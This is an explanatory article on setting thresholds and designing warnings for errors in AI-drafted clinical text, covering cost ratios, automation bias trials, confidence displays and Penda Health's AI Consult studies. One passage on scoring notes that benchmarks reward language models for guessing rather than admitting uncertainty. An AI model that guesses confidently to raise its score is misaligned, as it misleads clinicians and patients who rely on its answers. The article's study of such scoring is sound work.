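The software has to estimate how harmful an error would be before anyone knows whether there is one. It can roughly estimate this from the type of statement. For example, any mistake about an allergy could be serious. Checking the calibration for each type requires labelled errors of that type, and allergy errors may be too rare to provide many.

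Rogers (2023), in *Optimizing the Implementation of Clinical Predictive Models to Minimize National Costs*, simulated sepsis alerts with a separate threshold for each of 16 diagnostic categories. With a highly accurate model, separate thresholds saved US public insurers up to $4.6 billion a year, compared with $4.3 billion for the best single threshold. They made a larger difference with a weaker model, saving up to $3.7 billion compared with $3.0 billion. The dollar figures are very uncertain because the simulation scaled up data from one health system, and some of the researchers own shares in a company that develops related products. Still, separate thresholds plausibly help most when the model is weak.

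### A fixed budget of warnings

Another approach is to start from the number of warnings clinicians can handle. *From Sentiment to Signal* proposes agreeing on this number with the clinical team before anyone trains the model. In its example, software scores 20 intensive care patients six times a day, giving 120 scores. If it warns on 5% of them, staff get six warnings a day, and if only 20% of warnings are useful, about five of the six are not. If the team will accept no more than two warnings a day, the software can warn on at most 1.7% of scores. The team might also require at least one warning in three to be useful. If no threshold meets both conditions, the hospital needs a better signal.

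Suppose the clinicians in the earlier example receive 50 answers per shift. The lenient setting would give them about six warnings and the strict one two or three. If they could check only three warnings per shift, they would have to use the strict setting, even if catching an error is worth 19 false alarms. They would then miss about 10 more errors per 1,000 answers than with the lenient setting. A manager could use this figure when deciding whether to give staff more time for checking. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, by Singh, Shah and Vickers, gives a method for calculating the net benefit that a hospital can achieve with limited resources.

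When there are more candidates for a warning than the budget allows, the software should choose those with the highest expected value, p × B − (1 − p) × C, rather than those most likely to be wrong. With the made-up values above, warning about a 4% chance of a wrong allergy has an expected value of 3C, compared with 1C for a 10% chance of a wrong dose.

Under a strict cap of three warnings per shift, three minor warnings before noon would prevent the software from flagging a potentially fatal dose at two o'clock. It would be safer to choose a threshold that produces three warnings in an average shift and to exempt the most severe errors from any limit. The hospital should also review the warning budget whenever the model changes. If an update doubled the number of errors, a fixed budget would hide most of the increase from clinicians.

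### Where the cost ratio comes from

The simplest way to set the threshold is to ask clinicians how many warnings they would be willing to check to find one real error. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. This implies a threshold of 10%, at which finding the cancer is worth nine unnecessary biopsies. Published ranges can be wide. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a breast sample to an expert for review. A missed cancer counts as much as 19 unnecessary reviews at 5%, and about 2.3 at 30%.

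Patients may weigh the same harms differently. In Vickers and colleagues' examples, a man with school-age children would accept many unnecessary biopsies to avoid missing a cancer, whereas a man who dislikes invasive procedures would accept few. A clinician can adjust for this when discussing a biopsy with one patient. A warning system for draft notes has to apply the same threshold to thousands of patients, most of whom will never know it exists.

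Harm and cost data have large gaps, although they look more objective. Rogers estimated the cost of missing sepsis from insurance payments, which averaged about $24,000 more for patients who developed it than for similar patients who did not. These payments leave out the value of the lives that earlier treatment would save. In some categories, sepsis appeared to reduce costs, possibly because patients who die have shorter hospital stays. Rogers had no comparable data on false alarms and assumed that each costs between 1/27 and 1/17 as much as a missed case.

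The benefit of catching an error also depends on what the clinician can do about it. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally harmful side effect. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk is at least 10%. If it were twice as effective, the threshold would fall to 5%. Similarly, a warning that links to the correct medication list justifies a lower threshold than a warning about a diagnosis the clinician cannot check.

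### Who should choose it

Developers often leave the choice of threshold to others. *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score*, which tested models that predict whether emergency patients will deteriorate, deliberately set no thresholds and left the balance between missed cases and false alarms to healthcare providers or regulators. But a product needs a threshold to work, and a hospital that accepts the default also accepts the relative weight the vendor gave to each kind of error, usually without knowing what it is.

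Clinicians have to deal with most of the false alarms, while missed errors mostly harm patients. Vendors, who fear lawsuits, may prefer too many warnings. None of these groups should therefore set the threshold alone. A hospital committee that includes patients and the clinicians who will receive the warnings would be a sensible choice. It would publish the ratio it uses to weigh missed errors against false alarms, so that others can challenge it.

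A hospital that sets a warning threshold is weighing missed errors against false alarms, whether or not anyone has said so. If its software warns at a 20% chance of error, the hospital is acting as if catching an error were worth four false alarms. It makes this comparison even if, as *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* argues, it is impossible in most medical applications to measure the gain from a right decision or the loss from a wrong one. Although it may seem wrong to weigh a patient's injury against a few seconds of a doctor's time, those seconds matter to patients too, because a clinician who spends them on a false alarm has less attention for the next real error.

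A more serious problem is that the rule gives every false alarm the same cost. The first one in a shift may waste only a few seconds, while the thirtieth may lead a clinician to ignore all later warnings, so no single value of C can describe both. This is a good reason to combine a cost ratio with a budget, and to prefer a setting that does well over a range of ratios.

### What happens when language models receive the costs

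Researchers have recently begun testing whether language models can apply a cost ratio themselves. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) studied emergency triage using written cases from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service. In that test, ChatGPT Health sent only 48% of true emergencies and about 10% of other cases to the emergency department.

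Yamin and colleagues asked six models, each at three levels of reasoning, for the probability that a patient needed emergency care. In a separate conversation, they asked each model what the patient should do. A model that recommends emergency care whenever its estimate exceeds about 9% is acting as if a missed emergency were ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit. The researchers could therefore work out the ratio implied by each model's answers. This ratio varied widely between models and changed with the level of reasoning, so a hospital that switched models could change its threshold without meaning to.

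The models ranked the cases very well, with AUROCs from 0.95 to 0.99 in the main analysis. When the prompt stated that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary visit, GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, identified roughly 50% more emergencies with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of ChatGPT Health's poor performance came from its implicit priorities rather than a lack of medical knowledge. This is probably right, but lowering a threshold normally also increases false alarms, so the lack of any increase suggests that the original decisions were also inconsistent. The main analysis had only 64 emergencies, made up of 16 variations on each of four basic cases. With a broader definition that covered 640 emergencies, the AUROCs were 0.88 to 0.94.

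GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely, even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not enough, especially at extreme ratios. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded to the ratios with little or no reasoning.

Older models did much worse. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models from 2024 on labelling 768 women as high or low risk for diabetes. The researchers varied the stated cost ratio between the two types of error from 20:1 to 1:20 and worded the instruction in three ways. The answers shifted correctly with the costs in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording. Both successes came from the larger models with the original wording, and the same models failed when the researchers paraphrased it.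 With no stated costs, the four models labelled 51% to 72% of the women who did not develop diabetes as high risk.

Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, and training could help further. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) has models identify whether the cost of a false alarm or of a missed case is absent, then choose the action with the lower expected cost. For now, it seems safer to ask the model only for a probability and let ordinary software apply the threshold. The hospital then knows the exact threshold and can correct for poor calibration, which Yamin and colleagues found in most of their models.

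*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared GPT-5.5 with two specialists in patients with a bleed around the brain. Among patients who developed delayed cerebral ischemia, the model wrongly labeled 3.3% to 11.7% "low risk," depending on the day, while the specialists' rates ranged from 11.7% to 23.3%. But the model was also more cautious with patients who stayed well, labeling only 30.5% of them "low risk," compared with about 53% for the specialists.

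The model wrongly labelled very roughly 3 to 10 fewer of the 60 patients with the complication "low risk" than a specialist did. But it also failed to give that label to about 32 more of the 141 patients without the complication, some of whom might have had unnecessary scans or monitoring. This trade-off is worthwhile only if a false "low risk" label is at least 3 to 10 times as bad as an unnecessary precaution. That seems likely for a complication that can cause a stroke, but the specialists could have achieved something similar by using the label less often. Decision curves for the model and the specialists largely overlapped.

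### Scoring models with penalties for confident error

The same arithmetic can discourage models from guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" scores zero. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is greater than t.

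Suppose model A answers all 100 questions and gets 90 right. Model B answers 80, gets 78 right, and outputs "I don't know" for the other 20.

| Scoring | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 90 | 78 |
| Target 50% (penalty 1) | 80 | 76 |
| Target 90% (penalty 9) | 0 | 60 |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes basing penalties on real harm as impractical, because harm depends on the application and its users. That is true of a general benchmark, but a hospital choosing a model for one task knows both and can set the penalty from its own cost ratio.

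Developers can also use such penalties in training. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), earlier methods built one fixed penalty into the model, so users could not adjust its caution. The paper describes a training method that teaches a model to use the confidence target in the prompt to decide whether to answer. A hospital could then ask for 99% confidence on drug doses and 80% on a list of possible diagnoses, though it would still have to check on its own cases that the model meets those targets.

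For models that give a confidence score with every answer, Flores and colleagues recommend a metric that averages the cost of errors over the range of conditions a hospital expects. The Brier score instead weights every threshold from 0% to 100% equally. A hospital that would never set its threshold above 20% could easily pick the wrong signal with the Brier score, because most of the score would reflect thresholds the hospital would never use.

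## Showing the warning so that clinicians act on it

Once a hospital has chosen a threshold, it has to decide what clinicians will see on the screen. That depends partly on which errors they would catch anyway. If nearly every doctor would catch an error, warning them about it mostly wastes their time. But a warning about an error that nearly everyone misses could be very useful, even if it is often a false alarm.

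### What clinicians catch on their own

Training in AI doesn't seem to protect doctors from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. Half the physicians received suggestions without errors, while the other half received suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% with the sound suggestions and 73.3% with the flawed ones, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' top diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

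The trial had no group that worked without AI, so the gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. If these physicians would have scored 78% unaided, for example, about 7 of the 11.6 points would come from the benefit of good advice and only about 5 from the harm of bad advice.

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students 15 cases each, with five possible diagnoses per case. The students divided 100 percentage points among the diagnoses, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. When a student's first choice was right but GPT-4o was wrong, the student initially gave the right diagnosis about 80% on average. After students saw the wrong recommendation, with no explanation attached, that average fell to 36%. The recommendation clearly did harm, although students in their fourth to sixth year are presumably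 easier to sway than experienced doctors.

Doctors also miss errors in text that a model drafts for them. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained an inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to fix the errors adequately, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. If those ranges apply to each faulty draft, roughly four to eight physicians edited it without adequately fixing the error. Three-quarters of all the physicians considered the AI drafts safe.

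Editing a draft is weak evidence that a clinician has checked it. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* found that clinicians correct details such as names and drug doses, but that many of their edits turn paragraphs into lists, move text between sections or cut repetition. Fluent writing may also lead clinicians to trust false content. Yesil (2026), in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, describes a trial in which well-structured prose persuaded acute care doctors to act on fabricated research summaries.

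### Marking the words that doctors skim past

Some kinds of error are much harder to notice than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial in a paediatric emergency department that compared 58 discharge documents drafted by a language model with 59 that staff assembled from templates. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them.

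| Error in the model's drafts | Number | Corrected by doctors | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 16 |

The numbers are small and come from one hospital, but the difference is too large to plausibly be chance. A wrong expansion is easier to miss than an invented symptom, which stands out to a doctor who has just examined the child, because the expansion is usually a real medical term where one belongs.

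If the hospital had a perfect detector and doctors acted on every warning, it would fix 4 more additions and 16 more abbreviation expansions, so four-fifths of the benefit would come from the abbreviations.

Wrongly expanded abbreviations are a good reason to highlight particular words instead of rating the whole document. The software could underline each abbreviation that the model has expanded and show the original letters beside it. The clinician in African primary care whose "FGC" became "female genital circumcision" would have seen the mistake immediately. The software would need only a record of what the model changed, not an estimate of uncertainty. But it would also underline many correct expansions, and reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the final records as seriously consequential. A hospital would be right to keep these marks faint and reserve more intrusive warnings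 for errors that could injure someone.

A highlight can also link to its source. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that residents at NYU Langone, a health system in New York, edited a smaller share of AI-generated discharge summaries, but the senior physicians reviewing them flagged more inaccuracies. NYU Langone then linked every fact in a summary to its source. Doctors still have to choose which facts to check, though, and the paediatric trial suggests that they may choose badly.

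### A confidence rating and a traffic light

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a confidence display, a randomised trial. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had deliberately put serious errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numeric accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

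The physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because the warnings improved clinicians' decisions, not just the detection of errors. The trial tested the benchmark figure, the number and the colour together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

The 7.6 points are also an average over sound and flawed recommendations, and the published summary doesn't separate them. Two very different results would give nearly the same average:

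| | Change when advice is wrong | Change when advice is right | Average with half the advice wrong | Average with a tenth wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective doubt | +15 | 0 | +7.5 | +1.5 |
| General doubt | +25 | −10 | +7.5 | −6.5 |

If the display made physicians doubt all the advice, it would help in a trial where half the advice is wrong but do harm in a hospital where only a tenth is wrong. A trial of a warning should therefore report how often clinicians followed correct advice and how often they followed wrong advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* recorded the quality of the advice in its red alerts, whether the clinician followed it, and whether experts thought that decision was justified.

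The planted errors probably also made the rating look better than it is. Researchers inserted them into ChatGPT's answers, and other capable models may easily spot errors that ChatGPT didn't make itself. Those models would presumably do worse with errors that come from a misconception they share with ChatGPT. Qazi and colleagues have good evidence that physicians respond to a rating, but a hospital would need to test it on errors the model makes itself to find out whether it is accurate enough to justify that response.

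### Percentages and words

Khanna and colleagues' experiment also tested percentages. Some students saw one recommended diagnosis, while others saw a spread of probabilities, such as 60% for one diagnosis, 30% for another and 10% for a third. Half of each group also saw an explanation listing the symptoms and test results that supported the recommendation. GPT-4o was right in about 73% of cases. The table gives the average probability students assigned to the right diagnosis after seeing the advice.

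| What students saw | GPT-4o right | GPT-4o wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| One diagnosis with an explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Percentages | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| Percentages with an explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% |

Showing percentages without explanations lowered the average by 3.3 points when GPT-4o was right and raised it by 7.8 points when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancel out at 73% accuracy, and the break-even point is about 70% (7.8 / 11.1). If the effects stayed the same for a model that is right 90% of the time, showing percentages on every answer would lower the average by about 2 points. Showing them only on answers with a 45% chance of being right, like the flagged ones in the earlier example of 100 answers, would raise the average by about 3 points. The experiment therefore gives some support for showing percentages only on doubtful answers.

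Some of this comes from the measure itself. A student who copied "60%, 30%, 10%" would assign 60% to the right diagnosis even though she would have chosen it. The figures therefore overstate how much the percentages would change a treatment decision.

A raw number can mislead clinicians, for example if a token probability of 98% appears beside a doubtful answer. If a hospital shows a percentage, it should show the recalibrated one.

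Words such as "likely" avoid false precision, but one doctor may read "likely" as slightly better than even and another as nearly certain, and the hospital would not find out. Colours are just as vague unless someone has defined them. The hospital can reduce the ambiguity by tying each word or colour to a measured range and displaying both, for example "doubtful: about half of answers like this are wrong". This wording also gives the error rate for a group of similar answers, which is all a calibrated signal can provide.

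### Explanations that persuade

In the experiment with students, explanations made advice more convincing whether or not it was right. Across both formats, they raised the probability students assigned to the right diagnosis from 87.4% to 93.7% when GPT-4o was right, and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when GPT-4o was wrong. (The paper's abstract gives slightly smaller effects, of 4.3 and 4.6 points.) Overall, explanations raised this probability by about 3 points, because GPT-4o was usually right.

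Wrong advice did the most harm to students who had started with the right diagnosis. The probability they gave to that diagnosis fell to 36% when the advice came without an explanation and to 21% when it came with one. Explanations of right advice were most helpful to students who had started with a wrong diagnosis, raising the probability they gave to the right one from 75% to 88%.

Explanations also removed most of the caution that percentages had produced. Khanna and colleagues inferred how accurate each student believed GPT-4o to be from how far she moved her estimates. When the advice was wrong, students who saw only percentages trusted it too much in 63.5% of cases. Adding an explanation raised this to 76.2%, about the same as for a single diagnosis with no explanation (75.8%). The paper suggests showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is high enough, and projects that this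 would be worth 25% to 40% more than always showing them, but this projection is a calculation that has not been tested.

Experienced specialists responded differently in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues. In the experiment, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans, typing in their own answers. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

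| Format | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 15 of 20 | 5.0 points | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses | 13 of 20 (first on list) | 2.5 points | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 12.2 points | 91% to 94% | 30% |

The ranges arise because Spitzer and colleagues counted cases with correct explanations separately from those with incorrect ones. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

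Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find GPT-4's errors. The comparison with the list of five supports this, but radiologists shown the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those shown a bare diagnosis. Their advantage over the bare-diagnosis group seems to come from following right advice more readily, and from having slightly more of it to follow. GPT-4 made only four to seven mistakes per format, and made them on different cases in different formats. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but there was no significant benefit when they kept only the cases where it was right in every format or wrong in every format.

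The poor result for lists matters for warnings because offering several candidate answers is an obvious way to express doubt. In three of the 20 cases, GPT-4's list included the right diagnosis, but not at the top. Radiologists still usually chose the first diagnosis when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and so discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. A conformal set would not help much if doctors considered only the first answer.

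MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes tests of AI assistance for diagnosing skin disease. Primary care clinicians did best when they saw only the model's prediction, and wrong predictions did not mislead them. Lay participants trusted a language model's explanations, right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing.

Explanations may help readers who can check them, which would reconcile these results. A radiologist can look for the liver masses mentioned in GPT-4's explanation, while a lay person cannot test a general remark about a rash. The students were somewhere in between. This is conjecture, since the studies also differed in task, model and format, but it suggests that a display should give facts the clinician can verify and leave out general arguments for the answer.

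Unlike an explanation of the answer, a reason for doubt gives the doctor a reason to rely less on the model. "No kidney function on file" may be as persuasive as any other explanation, but it prompts the doctor to look up a result. If the reason is wrong, she wastes some time or abandons a good answer. Even a correct reason may not improve the diagnosis much, since ConfiDx made experts better at recognising uncertain cases without making their diagnoses substantially more accurate.

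### Requiring a second look

A hospital could also require clinicians to take a step before accepting an answer, such as recording their own diagnosis, opening the source passage, or asking a colleague to review the case.

Recording a diagnosis first did not protect the students from automation bias. All of them had committed to their own estimates, with money at stake, before GPT-4o's advice appeared, and those who were right still lost much of their confidence. Recording a diagnosis is still useful because the software can compare the clinician's diagnosis with the model's and warn only when they differ. The record also shows afterwards which clinicians changed their minds and whether they should have.

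Holding back the advice can make it less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment with students, late advice made a large difference, perhaps because students hold their first opinions less firmly than doctors do.

Review by a colleague can work. At NYU Langone, senior physicians found errors that residents had left in. But it doubles the number of people reading each draft. Compulsory clicks take less staff time, but decades of experience with interruptive alerts suggests that clinicians will soon click without reading. It seems sensible to require a second look only where the possible harm is severe and the clinician can settle the question quickly, such as when the draft states an allergy differently from the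 record.

### When no warning appears

A warning system also affects how clinicians read the text it doesn't flag. If the software marks two sentences in a discharge summary, a busy doctor may reasonably assume that the other 20 are fine and stop checking them.

This can cancel out the benefit of the warnings. Suppose a hospital's drafts contain 100 errors and clinicians would find 30 of them unaided, in line with the simulation of patient messages. Suppose also that they correct 60% of the errors the software flags. The table shows how many errors they correct, depending on what they do with unflagged text.

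| Sensitivity of the software | Clinicians check unflagged text as before | Clinicians stop checking it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 54 | 48 |
| 50% | 45 | 30 |
| 30% | 39 | 18 |

If clinicians stop checking, a hospital whose warnings have a sensitivity of 50% is no better off than it would be without the software. At 30%, it is considerably worse off, even if every warning is correct.

The relevant sensitivity covers all errors, including kinds the software was not designed to find. In Asgari and colleagues' notes, most major errors were omissions, so a check that caught every hallucination would still catch only 23% of major errors. If doctors took the absence of a warning to mean that the note was complete, they could easily miss more errors than they did without the check.

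An explicit all-clear is riskier than showing nothing. The traffic light in Qazi and colleagues' trial could presumably turn green on a wrong answer, and AI Consult displays a green tick when it has no concerns. A doctor who sees a green light on a discharge summary may assume that nothing is missing, even though the software did not check for omissions such as the penicillin allergy. A more accurate message would give the scope of the check, for example "28 statements matched to the record. Not checked for missing information." But if the same line appears at the bottom of every draft, doctors will probably stop noticing it within a week, so copying allergies straight from the record remains the better safeguard.

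A hospital can measure false reassurance before it starts using the warnings. It gives two groups of clinicians the same drafts, with the same known errors, and shows warnings to only one group. It then counts how many errors each group finds among those the software did not flag. If the group with warnings finds fewer, the calculation of net benefit should include that loss. Otherwise, the calculation treats an error the software misses as no worse than it would have been without the software.

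### Rewriting a weak warning

Suppose a doctor asks a model for the dose of enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, to treat a clot in a patient's leg. The model answers 1 mg per kilogram twice a day, which is a standard dose. The kidneys clear the drug, and the patient's record contains no recent test of kidney function. A typical warning would be:

> Caution: AI-generated content may be inaccurate. Confidence: 62%. Please verify before use.

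The doctor can't tell from this whether the doubt concerns the drug, the dose or the diagnosis. To verify the answer she would have to repeat the whole task, so she will probably either ignore the warning or stop using the model. A usable version would be:

> Check how often to give enoxaparin (answer: twice a day). No kidney function on file. If creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min, the usual dose is once a day. Order test | Enter result

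It has three parts:

| Part | In this warning | What it saves the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in doubt | Twice a day | Rechecking the drug and the amount |
| Reason | No kidney function on file | Guessing what the model lacked |
| Quickest check | Order a creatinine test or enter a result | Searching for a way to settle the doubt |

A doctor who has yesterday's result from another hospital can resolve the warning in seconds. A doctor without it can order the test and give the first injection while waiting, because the dose per injection is the same whatever the result. The warning therefore doesn't need to interrupt her, but it should become more prominent if the second injection is due and the result is still missing.

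The rewritten warning leaves out the 62% because the number adds nothing once the doctor knows which fact is missing, and it may reflect uncertainty about something else. The warning also leaves out the model's argument for the dose, since the students' results suggest that such an argument would make the doctor less likely to check. The rule about creatinine clearance should come from a drug reference that the hospital maintains, because the model could hallucinate if it wrote that sentence itself.

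Some signals show that the model is inconsistent but not why, as when ten sampled answers split mainly between pulmonary embolism and pneumonia. The warning can still name the claim in doubt and the main alternative, and suggest the test that would best distinguish them: "The model answered pulmonary embolism 6 times out of 10 and pneumonia 3 times. A CT scan of the lung arteries would help to separate them." Naming only one alternative keeps the warning short and makes it harder to mistake for a complete list. If the software can't suggest a check that the doctor could carry out, the hospital should consider withholding the answer or referring the case to a specialist.

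## Testing warnings in live care

Most of the experiments on displays used written cases with planted errors, so no patient's care depended on the answers. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model's warnings during ordinary visits. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows the result as a green, yellow or red signal. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently after three years of training and a supervised internship.

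The colours show GPT-4o's judgement of the clinician's work, not a calibrated confidence in its own advice, so a mistaken red alert looks the same as a correct one. Penda's figures on how often clinicians follow alerts are therefore only a rough guide to how they would treat warnings about a model's draft, but its testing methods would work for either.

### How AI Consult decides when to interrupt

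*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, which runs whenever the clinician leaves one of five parts of the record after typing in it: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications.

| Output | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell that she can open or ignore |
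| Red | Safety-critical concerns | A pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing |

Each output includes a reason and a suggested action. In one case, a toddler's blood test showed anaemia, but the clinician had diagnosed only tonsillitis. After a red alert, the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. In the first version, launched in 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and they did so in only 47% of consultations between July and September of that year, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. For the second version, Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Penda added the green tick later because, without it,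 clinicians waited in case an alert was still on its way.

The prompt sets the threshold in words rather than as a number. It defines each colour and gives examples, and Penda adjusted the threshold by rewriting them. In the examples, a four-year-old with a cough and no recorded breathing rate gets a red alert, while a four-year-old with mild stomach pain and no arm measurement (a check for malnutrition) gets a yellow one. Early prompts produced red alerts for many missing details in patients' histories. The details were reasonable to ask for, but collecting them all would have changed the clinicians' work too much, so Penda made the prompt more lenient. The drawback is that nobody can tell from the prompt how it trades false alarms against missed errors, so a hospital has to measure this.

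Testing also exposed a loop of repeated pop-ups. Sometimes a red alert about an earlier step appeared while the clinician was still typing. When she acknowledged it, the software acted as if she had left the field and checked her half-written entry, which could trigger another red alert. Penda's engineers fixed the problem by changing the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer started a check.

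### Measuring whether clinicians respond

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. AI Consult ran silently for the others, so Penda could compare the alerts one group saw with those the other group would have seen.

The main measure in OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in any category was still red. If a clinician fixes the problem, the next check will probably be yellow or green. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts had made little difference. This was partly because the software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, until engineers reduced the average response time to under three seconds. The paper reports that some clinicians also ignored red alerts because they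 did not realise how important the alerts were.

In March, Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how their left-in-red rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed near 40% in the control group. The share of visits in which the first check was red also fell in the AI Consult group, from 45% to 35%, but stayed at 45% to 50% in the control group. This suggests that clinicians with AI Consult learned to avoid problems before any alert appeared.

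A clinician can sometimes turn a red alert green by adding a sentence to her notes, without changing the patient's care. A hospital that rewards staff for a low left-in-red rate encourages this, so it also needs a measure that does not come from the software.

### What physicians found in the notes

To measure errors independently, Korom and colleagues asked 108 physicians to rate the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. The physicians did not know which clinicians had used AI Consult. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

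The study's headline gives 39,849 visits, but the two groups in its tables add up to 39,579. After the coaching began, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the control group. The published figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with AI Consult and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. Before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could easily have been chance.

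The physicians often disagreed about whether there was an error. Two of them rated 1,387 of the visits, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The physicians did not know which group a visit belonged to, so random disagreement is unlikely to have created the difference between the groups, but it makes the error rates uncertain.

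The ratings also provide a test of the colours. The table shows the share of visits with an error, by the colour of the last check in each category.

| Category | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours distinguished better from worse work in three categories, but not for tests. About one in five diagnoses and one in three treatment plans contained an error even when marked with a green tick. An alert that led to a correction usually ended up in another column, so the red column does not show the positive predictive value of the alerts clinicians saw.

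GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, also rated the visits. Its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians who work with one OpenAI model may learn to write notes that another scores highly.

AI Consult also seemed to lengthen visits. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits, and everyone who wrote the paper works for OpenAI, Penda or the county government. The random assignment and blinded ratings offer some protection against bias, but an independent trial was needed.

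### The randomised trial

That trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), began four days after the first study ended. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

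The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants called patients on days 3 and 14. Physicians who did not know the patient's group judged each possible failure.

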